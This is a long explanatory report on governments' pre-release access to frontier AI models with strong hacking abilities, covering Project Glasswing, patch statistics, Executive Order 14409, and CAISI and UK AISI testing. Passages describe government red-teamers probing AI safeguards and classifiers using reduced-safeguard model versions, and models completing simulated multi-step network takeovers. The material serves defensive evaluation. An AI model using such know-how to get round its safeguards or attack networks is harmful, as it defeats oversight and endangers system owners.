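# Limited government access to frontier AI models before release, and how it differs from wider state powers over AI

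## What is limited government access to a frontier model, and what goes beyond it?

Under limited government access, a developer lets a state body test or use a frontier AI model before the public can, for a stated purpose and usually for a fixed time. The developer still decides whether to release the model. In 2026 computer security became the main reason for early access. The newest models can find flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and power grids run on, and governments want those flaws repaired before attackers have equally capable models.

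Wider state powers go beyond examining a model. They are the authority to decide for others whether, when, to whom or on what terms a developer supplies a model, or to command or take over the developer. With them, a state can delay a release or dictate who may use the model. Much of the argument about early access is about whether it leads to these wider powers.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many different tasks, such as writing, translating, programming and answering questions. A model stops being a frontier model as stronger ones appear. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) quotes a looser definition used by US intelligence agencies, which covers any general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge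 of performance" on widely accepted public tests or similar assessments. Deciding whether a system is near enough takes judgement.

### How developers release a model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer adjusted during training. Whoever controls that file mostly controls the model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the ways of sharing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, but four stages are enough to describe government access.

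At first only the developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The developer may then give selected partners access. The next stage is general release, when anyone can sign up. The model still runs on computers that the company controls or rents, so the company can monitor use, filter answers and cut off customers. Some developers also publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model, run it privately and remove its safety controls. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

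This can also happen by accident. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to Solaiman.

Models with published weights ("open-weight" or "open" models) don't fit easily into early access arrangements. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the White House left them out of its testing framework. That is a sizeable gap, because some open models now come close to the best closed ones on tests of hacking skill, as the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

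### Why a model that finds flaws helps both sides

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner does not want, such as crash, reveal data or accept commands. A zero-day vulnerability is one that the people who could fix it do not know about. A patch is a change to the program that removes the vulnerability.

To repair a software flaw, someone has to find it and report it privately to the program's maintainers, who then write and test a patch. Every organisation that runs the program then has to install the patch. A hospital that puts off the update for a month stays open to attack for that month, however quickly the maintainers worked.

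Many software flaws used to survive for years because few people had the skill to find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that AI models have sharply reduced the skill, cost and effort this takes for everyone. Attackers can run the same search as defenders and exploit the flaws they find instead of fixing them. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, says such a model can help banks, utilities and hospitals fix their systems, but can also help criminals freeze payments or shut hospitals down.

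No rule about the model's abilities will cleanly separate these uses, but a developer or a government can influence who gets to search for flaws first. Early access gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how fast they patch and how soon someone else has a comparable model. The wait for a comparable model may be short. Anthropic announced its flaw-finding model in April 2026, and by August, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) described a growing family of similar models from several developers.

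### From GPT-2 to the order of June 2026

Developers limited access to their models years before governments asked for access before release. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and withheld it because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes the two methods the company chose. The first was staged release, in which OpenAI published larger and larger versions and watched for misuse after each. The second was partnership-based sharing, which gave outside researchers early access to the bigger versions.

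OpenAI released the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model in November. Four research institutions studied the full model before its release. Cornell University, for instance, studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. None of the four was a government agency, and OpenAI asked governments only to consider tracking the spread and abilities of AI systems more systematically. By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

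In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI formally agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, announced this in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

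On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model generally. Instead it gave access to eleven named partners, including Microsoft, Apple and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic added about 150 more on 2 June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Just Security complained that this arrangement depended on one company's goodwill, because no regulator could have demanded the model and no government could have stopped Anthropic from selling it to everyone.

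Also on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Trusted partners are organisations that get a model before general release, usually to defend important systems.

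Five public bodies recur in this story:

- CAISI tests AI models for the US Commerce Department and deals with the companies on the government's behalf.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence and cyber agency. Its director decides which models count as covered frontier models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) looks after the defence of civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure.
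- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models for the British government.
- The EU AI Office, inside the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

### Six things a government may do

The possible roles of a government run from the mildest to the most forceful.

1. It may learn about a model. California's SB 53 obliges developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. Just Security notes that neither law lets a regulator halt a release.
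2. It may test the model, as CAISI does under its agreements.
3. It may use the model to defend its own systems and other critical ones. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, reported that the agency had obtained Anthropic's model in June.
4. It may help choose who else gets the model early. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to select trusted partners together with the government.
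5. It may delay or forbid release, or bar some people from using the model. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, and the company suspended access for every customer in order to comply.
6. It may command the developer or take it over. RUSI reports that Trump and other officials have looked favourably on government stakes in AI companies. A minority stake falls well short of a takeover, though it would make the state part-owner of a firm whose products it tests.

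Limited access lets a government learn about a model, test it or use it for defense, while the developer keeps its say over what everyone else receives. Blocking a release and commanding a company are wider powers, because the state then decides for others. One practical test is whether the developer can still go ahead when officials dislike what they find. If it cannot, the government has a veto, even if official documents call the arrangement access. Where developers need official consent in practice although no law requires it, the result is de facto licensing.

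The line between defensive and offensive use can be unclear. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the NSA is testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks and assessing how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Looking for weaknesses in foreign networks is still government use of a model, and it takes no decisions away from the developer. But people who defend early access as a way to get hospital systems patched are hardly thinking of this use.

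The government role people disagree about is choosing who else gets early access. There is a decent case for letting officials help choose, because a company choosing alone may favour its customers or leave out its critics. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" so that outside auditors would not have to fear losing early access after an unflattering finding. A government also has reason to consider rural hospitals and small banks that a software company could overlook.

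But a government department is not a neutral board. When it chooses who receives a model, it appears to be deciding whom the developer supplies, which is part of the definition of a wider power. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the fact that the order is voluntary, but told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he worried about how vaguely it describes the choice of models and partners. In August, Axios could not establish who the partners would be, or whether foreign governments could qualify. If a developer may still supply an organisation that officials would have left out, the government is giving advice rather than controlling supply. The order refers to collaboration but does not settle what happens when the two sides disagree.

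### How one kind of access differs from another

In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience, "We want access to all the models." Defense One pointed out that this could mean using a company's online service, running a copy inside a government network, or receiving a model for security tests. Access varies in at least six ways, and an arrangement can be modest in one and far-reaching in another.

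Limited access differs from wider state powers first in its purpose. CAISI wants to measure what a model can do. By contrast, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 is closer to procurement than to testing, because it directs security agencies to give their own staff the best models (summarised in Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The length of the government's access before release was openly negotiated in Washington. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), a May 2026 draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, some in the industry wanted 14, and the signed text allows 30.

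Depth means how much of the model the tester can reach. An ordinary customer gets a model with its refusals and filters in place. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI also studies reduced-safeguard versions, which are copies with some or all of those protections removed. Testers can use such a copy to see what the model could do for someone who got past the filters, but the copy is also more dangerous if left unsecured.

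That makes it more important who can use the model. Axios reports that under the US framework, only a limited number of government employees may access a model during the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, and detailed logs record who opened it. Anthropic similarly limits access for private security professionals, who since October 2026 have applied for one of three tiers according to the work they do. This is graduated access, in which each step has its own limits on who can use the model, for what purpose and for how long.

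Secrecy can cover the model, the test results or the rules themselves. The White House finished its framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A company that took no part in the talks cannot know what its competitors agreed to.

Finally, access may be voluntary or compulsory. An American developer can decline to hand over a model, but it cannot refuse the "covered" designation. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes the think-tank head Christopher Koopman's objection that the NSA applies this designation through a secret test that nobody can contest. The EU AI Office's powers to demand information and carry out evaluations, by contrast, are set out in published law. Compulsory testing is still access, since a right to examine a model does not by itself include a right to block it. Even so,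 developers seem to care who examines their models. RUSI finds them reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

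## What is early access meant to achieve, and does it work?

Early access is meant to improve security by giving defenders time to find and confirm flaws, report them, and write and install patches before attackers can search for the same flaws with a comparable model. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reasoned that defending the world's computer systems might take years while models would improve substantially within months, so defenders had to start at once.

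For any single flaw, the head start works if:

time to find + confirm + report + patch + install < time until an attacker finds the same flaw

AI has shortened the time needed to find software flaws far more than the time needed to confirm, report and patch them or to install the patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview at two weeks, which presumably leaves out flaws that nobody had patched yet. By industry custom, whoever finds a flaw then waits about 45 days after the patch appears before publishing the details, so that users have time to update. Patching and this waiting period together take about two months, not counting the time to confirm and report the flaw.

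Early access can work only if the lead lasts for months and goes to defenders who will use it on software that matters. Somebody also has to write the patches and get them installed.

The release dates of later models give a rough idea of how long the lead lasts, though nobody can measure it. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after the Mythos announcement. The news outlet Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* describes Fable 5 as a consumer version of Mythos. Two weeks after that release, OpenAI gave approved defenders the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), it had the highest score the company had measured for a single model on CyberGym, which tests how well models can reproduce known software flaws.

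Open-weight models matter more, because nobody can block their misuse. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, puts their hacking skills only a few months behind those of the best closed models. That is enough time for one flaw to go through the whole sequence if work starts on the first day, but time is much tighter for thousands of flaws at once.

The 30 days the US order gives the government look short for patching flaws, because most of the companies and volunteers who would write the patches do not have the model yet. Officials could find many flaws in a month, but going by Anthropic's figures, maintainers would fix few of them in that time.

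### Who should go first?

Security researchers call the general idea differential access. The developer controls who can use a model with strong hacking skills so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. The developer can do this in three ways, depending on how dangerous the model is.

Under the "Promote Access" approach, the developer lets everyone use the model, sometimes by publishing the weights, and uses trials, subsidies or government help to encourage defenders to adopt it. This approach suits models that add little risk, for instance because open models can already do the same things.

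Manage Access is for medium risk. Users have to prove who they are and what they do, and the developer unlocks particular abilities for each of them. That takes a lot of administration, so it makes sense to begin with organisations whose work protects others, such as software suppliers and security firms.

Deny by Default is for models that could give an attacker something like the hacking power of a state. Only a few carefully checked defenders get access, under constant monitoring, and in the extreme case only the developer and governments do. Most other organisations then cannot use the model directly, but the developer can build a weaker tool for them, or a government can use the model to test their defences.

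Anthropic's Project Glasswing began close to Deny by Default. In October 2026 the company moved the project's members into one of its three tiers for security professionals, an arrangement closer to Manage Access.

Choosing the defenders is harder than choosing the approach. A developer has to consider how much depends on an organisation and whether its staff can handle a dangerous tool safely. A big cloud company does well on both counts. A rural water utility matters a great deal to the people it serves, but it may have no security specialists. The usual answer is to give the model to the utility's suppliers, since a repair in widely used software helps everyone who runs it. This protects the utility if it installs the updates, but it doesn't help with old software written only for that utility.

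### What the Glasswing partners found

Glasswing started with the suppliers. Its named partners included Amazon Web Services, Google, Cisco, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, alongside the companies already mentioned. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that support the security of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

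The model's early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers had patched both by the time Anthropic announced the project.

By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them serious, with fewer false alarms than its team expects from human testers. Outsiders cannot check the total of ten thousand, because the partners keep the details private while the flaws are open to attack. Anthropic also did not say how many of these flaws the partners had fixed.

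The clearest success is Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Earlier in the year, the older model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).

Mozilla is in an unusually good position, though, because every step on the left of the inequality is either under its control or automatic. It has its own engineers, controls the code, and sends updates directly to a browser that normally installs them by itself.

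### Six per cent

Most open-source projects have no such advantages. Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic scanned more than a thousand of these projects itself. By 22 May the model had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had estimated.

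The next step after checking flaws is reporting them to maintainers. About six weeks after Anthropic announced the project, 1,596 flaws had been reported to 281 software projects, and maintainers had patched 97, or about 6%. These figures come from the company's own count, which Coopersmith (2026) passed on to an open-source security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calculated the same rate and added that the patched flaws were less than 1% of everything the model had found.

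The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) keeps gives figures for November too.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

Some of the 1,596 reports had only just gone out by May, so the 6% patched by then reflects work in progress, not a failure rate. Maintainers also seem to have dealt with the worst flaws first. They had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic counted as high or critical (about 14%), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (about 2%).

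In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most reports were still well within the 90 days that finders customarily allow before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. The people who repair open-source software already had more work than they could handle, and several had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

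The first reason was much weaker by November, because every flaw reported in May was long past 90 days. The share of flaws patched had doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Between May and November, the number of reported flaws rose by roughly 150 a week and the number of patches by 23. If anything, the first figure understates how many reports were made each week, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that in November the company stopped counting many reports that turned out to be duplicates.

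Even 629 is a generous measure of safety, because it counts patches that maintainers have released. Anthropic warns that users may not have widely installed them.

Some critics distrust the numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but found "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. But publishing the details of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. As a partial answer, Anthropic posts a digital fingerprint of each finding in a public ledger now and the details later, so anyone can check that the company did not alter the record in between.

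The ledger has not settled the matter. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in it, against 629 on Anthropic's dashboard for the same date. Part of the gap may come from the ledger's delay in revealing details, but outsiders cannot reconcile the two numbers. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, judged that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities. Those reports came through a newer service in which maintainers do more of the checking. Anthropic's figure of 94% genuine findings covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

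Garrity reports that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that VulnCheck could credit to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But attacks would also be rare if the head start were working, because defenders would have patched the flaws before anyone attacked them. In these data, such flaws look the same as ones that no attacker would ever have wanted.

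### Daybreak and the shortage of people to fix things

OpenAI came to the same conclusion about patching when it expanded its Daybreak programme in June 2026. It wrote that defenders now had more flaws than they could deal with, that repair had become the slowest step, and that vulnerability reports on their own "do not protect anyone".

Daybreak helps defenders in several ways. Approved security specialists can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests than the ordinary model. Firms such as CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and IBM can build a less specialised model into the services they sell, so their customers benefit without using it directly. A third tool, Codex Security, scans an organisation's code and proposes repairs. Between March and June it examined more than 30,000 codebases, and human reviewers marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed. OpenAI also counts more than 500,000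 other findings as fixed, but this is weaker evidence because its software made that judgement automatically.

These totals are far larger than the ones for open-source software, mainly because of who owns the code. Anthropic saw the same difference when businesses used its scanning product and a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can tell an employee to repair it. An open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who has never met the person reporting the flaw and has many other reports to read. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

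OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits set up Patch the Planet, which pays security experts to work with maintainers. The experts check the findings, remove duplicates and prepare patches before a maintainer has to look at anything. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl and the programming language Python. In the first week, Trail of Bits engineers found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects and submitted 64 proposed code changes, according to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI says maintainers accepted dozens of patches from that first sprint. That is few compared with Anthropic's thousands of reports, but the project helps with checking and patching, where the work had piled up.

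### Two months of warning and one bad night

The fullest test of a head start so far came in October 2026 and involved two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on other people's web servers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found both flaws. PHP's maintainers worked on the repairs in private for about two months, while companies including Cloudflare prepared protections for their customers.

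News of the flaws then leaked and spread overnight, hours before the official patch appeared on 21 October. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, reports that Cloudflare saw early attacks and that public agencies in the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline as a precaution. The security company Palo Alto Networks counted 22.6 million installations that might be vulnerable. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, calls the process a model of cooperation in some ways, until it broke down at the decisive moment.

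I would not call this a failure of early access, because without the two months there would have been no patch to install that day. But even with better planning, defenders who find a flaw and write the patch in secret cannot secretly ask millions of website owners to install it. Most owners can only start patching on the day everyone, including attackers, learns of the flaw. A company like Cloudflare can partly get around this by blocking some attacks on its customers' sites before those customers do anything.

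Wiz's discovery also matters because, if two teams of defenders found the same flaws within a couple of months, an attacker might have found them too. OpenAI has since used its experience with PHP to draw up a five-stage plan for such cases. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, notes that the plan leaves maintainers to decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Governments' own systems

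Governments also want early access to protect their own networks. The most quoted evidence that it helps comes from Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a hearing on 11 June 2026, Warner said that General Joshua Rudd had told him about tests of Anthropic's AI model Mythos. Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network defence force. In Warner's account, Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ..." Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* reports that Warner made the remark at a hearing of his own committee.

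Straight Arrow reports that the NSA's own testers had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in the agency's networks, and TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* also describes a controlled exercise. People online soon wrongly repeated the story as news that an AI had hacked the NSA.

The remark is weak evidence even when people quote it correctly. It is Senator Warner's account of what a general told him, and Warner was arguing at the time for compulsory testing of models before release. Shashank Joshi, who quoted it in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to take it literally and that the result "surely depends on using Mythos alongside other tools under very particular conditions." The NSA has not published its findings. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) takes the speed of discovery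 seriously but points out that old and custom-built systems are hard to modernise.

Mythos probably helped the NSA's testers find weaknesses quickly, but the networks are safer only if someone has repaired them, and whether anyone has is unknown. On the civilian side, CISA obtained full access to Mythos in June. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, reports that the agency had lost nearly a third of its workforce since January 2025. With fewer people to act on the flaws Mythos finds, CISA will get little benefit from finding more of them.

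Other governments have their own arrangements. By late June, OpenAI had given trusted access to partners in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and to EU institutions including the cybersecurity agency ENISA. OpenAI did not report what any of them had fixed.

### What if attackers catch up anyway?

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, and his co-signatories dispute that Mythos is uniquely capable. If they are right, holding it back slows attackers less than supporters of the delay think, because attackers can do much of the same work with models they already have.

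Anthropic acknowledges that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. The PHP case also suggests that public models can find vulnerabilities. Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol, which Brockman describes as publicly available, although members of Patch the Planet could also get models that OpenAI keeps from the general public.

Anthropic's defenders can point to Firefox, in which Mozilla found 22 flaws with the older model and 271 with Mythos Preview. This was not a controlled comparison, because the two efforts covered different versions of the browser and Mozilla's engineers had gained practice in between. Better evidence is that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated multi-step attacks that the UK AI Security Institute uses as tests. Mythos was probably a real step forward in April, but not so far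 ahead that other models were harmless.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection. They think resilience matters more than control over who gets a model, because openly available models follow the best closed ones within months. Resilience means building systems that hold up reasonably well whoever attacks them and with whatever tools. In computer security, much of this is familiar work, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, setting safer defaults, keeping good logs, and dividing networks so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest. These measures help even when a patch arrives late or nobody knows that a flaw exists.

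Most supporters of early access would agree with all of that, and Anthropic recommends several of the same measures. But they argue that resilience takes years to build, especially where the equipment is old, and that a few months' lead still lets defenders repair some of the worst flaws in the meantime. The PHP maintainers, for example, made good use of their two months.

I find this reply convincing for a limited number of severe flaws in widely used software, but much less so as a defence of finding everything as early as possible. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down already had more reports than they could handle, and giving the model to another hundred organisations would not have given them more time to deal with them. Funding for maintainers and help with patches would have, and both are worth having whether or not the lead lasts.

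The head-start argument would look stronger if AI could also make the repairs. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of the company's system had generated patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. The run cost only $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 a flaw. But maintainers still have to review patches before accepting them, since a bad one can break something else or create a new vulnerability, and server owners then have to install the accepted patches.

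That last step can be quick when very little is at stake. Brockman asked a publicly available model to inspect his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes. It then fixed them in about an hour, partly by changing settings in his Cloudflare account and moving the whole site from Amazon's servers to Cloudflare's. A hospital could not let a model make changes like these to the computers that run its intensive care unit.

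## How do government testing bodies get access before release?

CAISI and UK AISI test unreleased models because developers let them, whereas the EU AI Office can demand access by law. Still, the documented tests of unreleased models come from CAISI and UK AISI, partly because EU law deals mainly with models already on the market and partly because developers are warier of a tester that can also fine them.

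### CAISI's agreements

The American arrangement began with two memoranda of understanding, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. NIST did not publish the texts because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). It announced that the institute would study how to measure and reduce risks, and would suggest safety improvements to both companies in close collaboration with its British counterpart. Within four months, the two institutes had published results from joint pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

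When CAISI added partnerships with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it also disclosed that it had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST said the changes reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but it did not list the terms that had changed. A spokesperson confirmed that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

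By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models not yet released to the public. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards. Specialists from other parts of government can take part in the tests. CAISI also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of AI and national security experts from several agencies who give regular feedback.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which matters because some tests need knowledge about weapons or the government's own networks that it may be unable to share with a company's staff. CAISI's current mandate, however, is to lead unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The June order has the Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly develop its classified benchmark, including deciding which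 models it covers.

Microsoft's description of its agreement sounds more like joint research than inspection. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reported that the company and government scientists will build shared datasets and procedures for testing its models "in ways that probe unexpected behaviors". Microsoft signed a similar agreement with UK AISI.

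CAISI cannot block a model's release. NIST's notice describes the aims as sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and making sure the government understands what AI can do. If CAISI's testers find something alarming, they can tell the developer and warn colleagues elsewhere in government.

### A tester with an uncertain place in Washington

By the afternoon of 11 May, six days after the May agreements were announced, the link to the announcement led to an error message. It later led to CAISI's general website. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, could get no explanation from the Commerce Department or the White House. A month later, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that CAISI had been told to remove the announcement while the White House worked out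 its executive order.

The order President Trump then signed gave CAISI no role. Ilona Cohen, a former Obama administration lawyer who now works for the security company HackerOne, told Axios that people would ask whether the government was reducing the centre's role or redefining it. The centre's director in May, Chris Fall, had taken over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out four days into the job.

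CAISI continued its work, and by November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it had made the agreements under its old name. That month PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A measurement body is useful to a government largely because its results do not depend on what anyone in the government wants to hear, and informal reporting lines make that independence harder for outsiders to judge.

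The administration meanwhile wanted more developers to take part. On 24 June, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, called Meta the lone holdout among the major US developers. The headline quotation in Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, suggests that a deal was close. The review programme was voluntary, but being the only large company outside it is uncomfortable when the White House is publicly asking why it has not joined. That pressure falls some way short of de facto licensing, because nobody reported that Meta needed an agreement to release a model.

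Little of what CAISI learns about unreleased American models reaches the public. The recent assessments of named models on NIST's list of publications cover Chinese systems, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and two versions of Z.ai's GLM-5. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, after its release but before the planned publication of its weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated the model well below the latest frontier models at hacking. CAISI needed no agreement with Moonshot to publish that result. But an American developer that hands over an unfinished product in confidence might stop doing so if CAISI published every result.

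### What British testers receive

UK AISI has tested models before release since early 2024 and, like CAISI, relies on developers' consent. It publishes more than CAISI about individual frontier models, and there is also more public information about what its testers receive.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company's work with both institutes grew from initial consultations into continuing access at several stages of a model's development. Government researchers received model configurations that the public never gets, and internal security information. They also looked for ways around the safeguards, using early versions and data from the classifiers. These are separate filters that check for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI also gave UK AISI non-public tools and details of its safeguards, according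 to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

This depth of access lets testers measure what the model itself can do with the filters off, and use inside knowledge of how the filters work to test how well they hold when on. A tester who has only the public version and fails to get a dangerous answer cannot tell whether the model was unable to produce one or a filter blocked it.

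The second job has led to repairs. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that findings from the government tests led Anthropic to change its defences, and UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as finding weaknesses and helping to fix them. These flaws are in the AI products themselves, unlike the flaws in browsers and operating systems that the Glasswing partners looked for. They are also much easier to repair, because the developer owns the product and has not yet sold it. The evidence comes from the developers and testers, who both have reasons to present the work as worthwhile, but it is plausible because an outside team with good access usually finds something.

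### How UK AISI tested Mythos

The institute's best-known results concern Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

The first was a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. Mythos Preview completed them in 73% of its attempts. But each exercise tests only one narrow skill, while a real intrusion requires dozens of steps in the right order across several machines.

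UK AISI built simulated networks called cyber ranges, including The Last Ones, which imitates a company's network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

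Mythos Preview did not finish the other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on technology that runs industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result is little evidence of its skill with industrial systems.

Anthropic then gave the institute a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. That checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten.

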